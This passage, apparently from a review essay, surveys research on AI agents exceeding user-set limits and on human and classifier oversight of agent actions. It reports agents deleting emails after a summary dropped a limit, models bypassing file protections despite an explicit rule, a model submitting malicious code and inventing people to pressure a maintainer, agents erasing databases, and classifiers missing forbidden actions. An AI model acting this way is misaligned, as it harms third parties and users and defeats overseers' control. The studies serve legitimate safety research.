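Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may not explain the whole difference, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mostly in tasks where the boundary was easy to notice, or more cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the area of work, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs where the agent asked, but that adjustment can't remove differences between individual tasks.

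Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort asked a question in only 66 of 858 runs. It overstepped in one of those 66, compared with 21.1% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort asked in 40% of its runs, and overstepped in 15.3% of those and 16.8% of the rest. If asking itself reduced overstepping, we would expect the two models to benefit more similarly.

In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked a question and overstepped, the first question came after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. If we count only questions asked before any overstep, agents overstepped in about 5% of runs with a question and 25% of runs without one. But this comparison is biased in favor of asking, because an agent that oversteps in its first minute has had no chance to ask.

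The simulated user also replied at once and refused every forbidden proposal. Real users may be away, change their minds, or agree to a proposal because of how the agent words it. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people are needed before anyone concludes from the association that asking helps. Making agents ask in a random half of the runs could also settle part of the question.

### Limits that disappear from a summary

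An agent can read only so much text at once. When a conversation approaches that size, the software usually replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied what happens to limits the user set earlier. They had in mind a February 2026 case in which Meta's director of AI alignment told her assistant to confirm before acting and then watched it delete emails from her inbox.

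In Wang and colleagues' version, an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b reviews an inbox and suggests what to delete, and the user adds "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passes 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), the software summarises it. The user then sends a message such as "continue", which does not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

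The summary kept the limit in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75, so losing the limit probably explains most of the deletions. When the user repeated the limit right after the summary, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. Some may have remained because the summary can also change the task. In one session it turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional and spam emails.

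A robot that treats unknown features as locked would still go around the carpet if it forgot that the carpet was off limits, because the carpet would become an unknown feature again. The email agent treated anything the summary didn't forbid as permitted, so when the summary left out a limit, the agent stopped following it.

Wang and colleagues then tested a wider range of limits. They wrote 15, including rules about actions, what information to reveal and how to reach an answer, and inserted them into long records of chats, tool use and online research. The summarising methods they tested kept 17% of the limits on average. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model among them, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of record. Limits about how to do the work were the least likely to be kept.

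Users can make a limit a little more likely to survive summarising. With one summariser, introducing the limit as "an important constraint" raised its chance of survival from 24% to 38%. Limits near the end of a conversation usually survived more often than those at the start, and limits in short conversations survived much more often than those in long ones. But the test was somewhat artificial, because Wang and colleagues wrote the limits themselves and made many of the records by joining separate conversations on similar topics. So they also took 126 limits that programmers had written in real bug reports and followed them through the coding agents' sessions, where no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

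Wang and colleagues propose keeping the limits in a separate list. A small model reads only the user's messages, picks out anything that sounds like a lasting limit, and adds it to a list that the software attaches to every summary. The list retained between 90% and 95% of the limits. When a model had to choose between two actions, one of which broke the limit, it chose correctly about 54% of the time with an ordinary summary, barely above chance, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. The list only covers limits that the user has stated. Because it adds at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens, it is hard to see a good reason for agent software not to have one.

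### Agents that knew and went ahead

An agent may break a rule even when the rule is still in its context. Lim and Neo tested for this using 100 real coding sessions from a public collection. They cut each session off partway through and had the model under test continue as the agent, while another model simulated the user and the computer. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations each, for a total of 900 audits.

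In one situation, where the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. These agents misjudged what the user wanted, so they belong with the agents that nobody had told about a limit.

In another situation, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be protected against changes. Each of the three models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. An agent could reasonably take the protection for a fault that it should repair, so Lim and Neo repeated the sessions with a rule in the project's instructions that agents must not edit protected files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped bypassing the protection completely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions.

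In one of these sessions, Kimi K3 called the rule a hard constraint and then concluded that it needed to work around the rule. Clearer wording would not have helped, since the model had understood the rule. The finding agrees with a report by Kimi's developer, Moonshot, that the model is excessively proactive. Because the samples are small, the true rate for Kimi K3 could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, and zero in 100 doesn't rule out a rate of 2% or 3% for the other two.

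### The AI Security Institute's July incident

A much more serious case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), agents under test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July 2026. Their task was to obtain protected information from a simulated computer network. To see what the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks.

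According to Thubron in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, AISI ran its cyber tests 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

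Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports AISI's explanation that the behaviour came from persistence with the task, which mistakes in the prompts had made harder in some runs. AISI could not say when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. If Mythos 5 had believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation, it would have lacked a fact, like a robot that cannot see what is in a box.

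Kumari (2026), drawing on analyses from October 2026, reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI tested whether the model attacked because it did not know its targets were real. Researchers repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. It continued the attack and, when asked whether this would cause harm, often acknowledged that it would. The incident therefore fits best with agents that know the relevant facts and act anyway.

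The case is an imperfect fit because the model's reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated to justify the attack, so it is hard to say in what sense it knew they were real. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, agents should treat side effects as real by default. An agent that did so would not have needed to determine whether the maintainer existed.

In its own analysis, Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% comes from one moment in one run, after the model's first attempts had failed, so it is not an estimate of how often the model would attack in general. The comparison between models is more useful because they all faced similar conditions and most usually did not attack, which suggests that the difficult situation was not enough by itself to cause the behaviour.

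### The Replit and PocketOS losses

People in this debate often cite two cases in which agents deleted real data. In July 2025, an agent on the software-building service Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment. In 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running a Claude model, erased the production database of the company PocketOS during a migration, along with the backup on the same storage volume.

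*Overeager Coding Agents* bases its scenarios about data destruction and excessive clean-up on the Replit case, which classifies the case by the damage done. Neither case can be classified by cause, because the benchmark's account doesn't include what people had told the agent. If nobody had told the Replit agent to leave the live data alone, its failure resembles that of the agents that removed the credentials while cleaning up. If somebody had, the agent either lost the instruction or ignored it. The session log could distinguish these two possibilities, since it would show whether the instruction was still in the text the model was reading when it acted.

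In the PocketOS case, the deletion ran without a prompt for a person to confirm it. Such a prompt could have stopped the agent whether it didn't know the limit, had forgotten it, or ignored it.

### Who draws the line

A measured rate of overstepping depends on where someone thinks the limit lies. Wang and colleagues have the least trouble with this, because their user states the limit and an email is either deleted or not. When the limit is unstated, someone has to judge what the user would have minded.

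In *Overeager Coding Agents*, the researchers decided which actions were forbidden in each scenario, and a program flagged runs that appeared to overstep. Two people checked 50 runs and agreed with each other on 88%. They upheld 19 of the program's 25 flags and found no overstepping that it had missed. All six false alarms came from one type of scenario, about files that change between a check and an action, in which a faulty rule could fire on an empty record. That type made up about 18% of the flagged Claude Code runs in one repetition of the benchmark, so the rates for the three bolder tools are probably somewhat too high.

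AuthorizationBench uses cases that somebody had already described as overstepping, and a model judges whether the agent did the same thing. A person who labelled 100 runs agreed with the judge on 97. In one of the disagreements, a user had asked an agent to send her show dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, the city and the type of ticket. The person thought this went beyond the request, while the model classed the extra details as harmless context. Zhang and colleagues count only the actions they listed for each task, so they miss any overstepping they didn't anticipate. Their 19.2% could therefore be too low, although the tasks come from known failures and may be harder than ordinary errands, which would push the figure up.

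Lim and Neo's reviewer could decide 28 audits and agreed with the judge on 25 of them. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation while answering a question. The judge had instructions to count any edit, but the reviewer did not think these edits mattered. If real users agree with the reviewer, the 31% for Kimi K3 overstates how often it would annoy them.

The models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Lim and Neo built their audits on real sessions to avoid this. When a judge compared transcripts with genuine ones, it took 42% of their audits to be real, compared with 43% of real sessions and 29% of audits that a model had invented from scratch. In five of the 900 audits, the agent raised the possibility that the situation was artificial, but it never said outright that it was. These counts miss any suspicions that the agent didn't put into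 words.

A model that suspects it is being tested might overstep less because it thinks somebody is watching, or more because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so measured rates could be too low or too high. People usually worry about the first effect, but the AISI incident suggests the second is also a risk. Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a simulation, and that belief seems to have made it bolder.

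## Can people be relied on to answer?

In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user overstepped less often than those that did not, but the user was a program that refused every forbidden proposal. The robot in the building also has an ideal owner, who understands each question and answers it truthfully. By contrast, real people using Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

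Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so that rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since someone may reject a plan only because she prefers another approach. Still, the gap suggests that people read plans but approve commands without reading them.

Many users avoid some or all permission requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced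 users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users, so some of them may have switched from approving each action to watching the agent work.

### One dangerous command

To measure how closely people check permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each coding session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran whatever the tester decided. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed.

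The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results a week before making that product the default for most individual users. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a deleted database would not have hurt them. Developers protecting their own code might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the planted commands were obvious. A request that only slightly exceeds what the user asked for would presumably be harder to spot.

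Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the earlier evidence, but users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

### What a "yes" is worth

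Suppose that 90% of the actions an agent asks about are allowed, and that people approve all of those and 86.4% of the forbidden ones, as the testers did. After a "yes", the probability that the action is allowed is

$$P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.864} \approx 0.912$$

The answer raises the agent's confidence from 90% to 91%. At the rate testers reached after 50 requests, a "yes" raises it by half a percentage point.

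In the building, the robot puts the chance that the owner has locked the carpet at 30%. A "yes" from an owner like these testers lowers that to 27%. A robot that tolerates at most a 5% risk still could not cross, so asking would not have helped. For a "yes" to bring the risk down to 5%, the owner would have to refuse about 88% of the requests she ought to refuse.

A robot that treats unknown features as locked takes any "yes" at face value. Its guarantee depends on its list of free features being correct, and a careless "yes" can put a locked feature on that list, where it stays for later errands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may only reflect fatigue.

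Asking more often does not make up for poor answers. If a robot's route changes 20 features, each 99% likely to be free to change, and it asks nothing, it has an 18% chance of breaking a limit. If it asks about all 20, and the owner approves 86.4% of what she should refuse, the chance is still about 16%. She would probably also pay less attention as the list went on. Methods that minimize questions therefore save the owner's time and help maintain the quality of her answers, although even the early refusal rate of 17% is far too low to rely on.

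### A classifier in place of the person

In most cases, auto mode has a model judge whether the user's words cover the action instead of asking the user. Commands that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check. For everything else, a first stage gives a quick verdict and leans towards blocking, and a second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. If the model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

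Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The question "Can we fix this?" does not authorise a fix. This is close to the strict rule for unknown features, except that the permissions come from ordinary conversation.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or search results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and malicious text in a web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier also has no record that a search for Sophia Silva found two reservations. If a user never named a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

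When it introduced the system, Anthropic reported these errors:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real out-of-scope actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the system bearable to use but lets more harm through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were the mistakes about consent described earlier, which a single "yes" to a similar action could cause. The classifier uses people's answers as evidence, so careless answers can still mislead it. Anthropic concedes that the classifier may make things worse for someone who checks every action carefully.

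*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system OpenAI built for its Codex agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. In a typical 10,000 actions, 720 need review. The reviewer denies 7, after which Codex finds another way in 4 cases and asks the user in 3. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of invented cases of overstepping, though testers found ways to mislead it.

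It approves about 99% of real requests, which is more than Claude Code's users do. A reviewer with good judgement can therefore have a high approval rate, and that judgement can be tested only with planted or known violations.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 128 deliberately vague requests, in which permitted and forbidden targets were next to each other. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 forbidden actions the agent attempted (81%), including 17 of 22 on requests to clean up old branches, much like the one in Anthropic's log. It also blocked 22 of 111 permitted actions.

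Part of the cause was that the classifier never checks edits inside the project. When the command for cancelling a job or deleting a file was missing, the agent edited the underlying records directly. But the classifier also let through 70.3% of the forbidden actions it did check. Ji and colleagues say their figures are not comparable with the 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases. They tested the April 2026 version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a project has unsaved work that a command would destroy. Their result is still a reason for caution about unstated limits, which matter when requests are vague.

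### Studies in which people did better

Other researchers have found people more alert than Anthropic did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's stated goals. The group that had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed and may well have welcomed. The group blocked about 68% of the other six.

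Yan's participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers in two ways. Well over a third of the requests they saw overstepped, so they had reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many routine ones. Yan's participants also read a plain description of what would happen, such as the purchase of a $25 lounge pass, while the testers had to interpret a command. Everyday use of a coding agent is closer to Anthropic's conditions in both respects.

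For a second group in Yan's study, a model reviewed each action first. It correctly sent all seven oversteps to the person, but people approved 46% of them. A classifier that detects a dangerous action and asks the person prevents it only if the person refuses, which is a reason for auto mode to block first.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They blocked only about 40% of the oversteps, the worst result of the three groups. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the oversteps they saw. Yan assigned some of this group later and not at random, but it still seems likely that people put off such decisions when they can.

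Surveys of developers also suggest that many people approve requests without reading them closely. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands, without close review. The figure was only slightly lower, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code.

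Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful review. Among those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users might both hear more and approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, and people probably understate their own carelessness.

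People may also be unable to tell when their checking is weak. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An agent therefore can't fix the problem by asking people whether they are sure.

### Consequences instead of commands

Even a person who is paying attention may not be shown enough to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

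Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people give better answers when an agent asks better questions. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Some steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor an innocently named file that it has filled with the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction.

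With a conventional request, people approved 55% of the forbidden actions. When the request showed the exact action, the original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. Another version gave the same facts but put the restriction at the top and stated the combined effect in a sentence or two, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and people approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be chance, since the 95% interval ran from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

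The better question also took more work to answer. The median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, reported workload rose from 27 to 43 on a 100-point scale, and approvals of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. This extra burden is acceptable for a few questions a day, but not for hundreds.

The table applies the calculation above to these studies, again supposing that 90% of requests are for allowed actions.

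| Who answers | Allowed actions approved | Forbidden actions approved | Chance the action is allowed after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, one planted command (Anthropic) | 100% (assumed) | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| Volunteers, conventional request (Hossain and colleagues) | 91.7% | 55.0% | 93.8% |
| Public, plain description (Yan) | 94.1% | 40.3% | 95.5% |
| Volunteers, combined effect stated (Hossain and colleagues) | 85.8% | 24.2% | 97.0% |
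| Classifier, at introduction (Anthropic) | 99.6% | 17% | 98.1% |
| Classifier, vague requests (Ji and colleagues) | 80.2% | 81.0% | 89.9% |

The rows can't be ranked fairly, because each study used a different kind of forbidden action. The classifier appears near both the top and the bottom of the table. On vague requests, it approved permitted and forbidden actions at about the same rate, so its approval didn't indicate whether an action was permitted.

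### Plans instead of single steps

Since people push back on plans far more than on commands, an agent could ask one question about the whole job. The robot might ask, "May I push box b2 aside and open door d2 to get to the switch?" The owner then sees what the changes are for and answers once. But if she says no, the robot learns only that she objects to something in the plan. It would have to ask again to find out whether the box, the door or both were the problem, so she needs a way to refuse part of a plan. Salerno and colleagues make a related recommendation, that software should let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

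A plan can also read well but be wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents for everyday tasks, users' involvement improved flawed plans but sometimes made good ones worse, and it did not help users judge how far to trust the agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found errors faster and felt more confident with a new display of the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

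One question at the start may not be enough for a long job. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to place checkpoints to minimise the total time people spend checking, correcting and redoing an agent's work. In a test with 48 participants, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The study measured mistakes in the work, not forbidden actions, but the same trade-off applies, and a checkpoint is worth much more before an irreversible step than after it.

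Developers seem to want much the same thing. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Such moments are much rarer than shell commands, so a person could think about each one. But the agent has to recognise these moments first, and the models in AgentAbstain often failed to do so.
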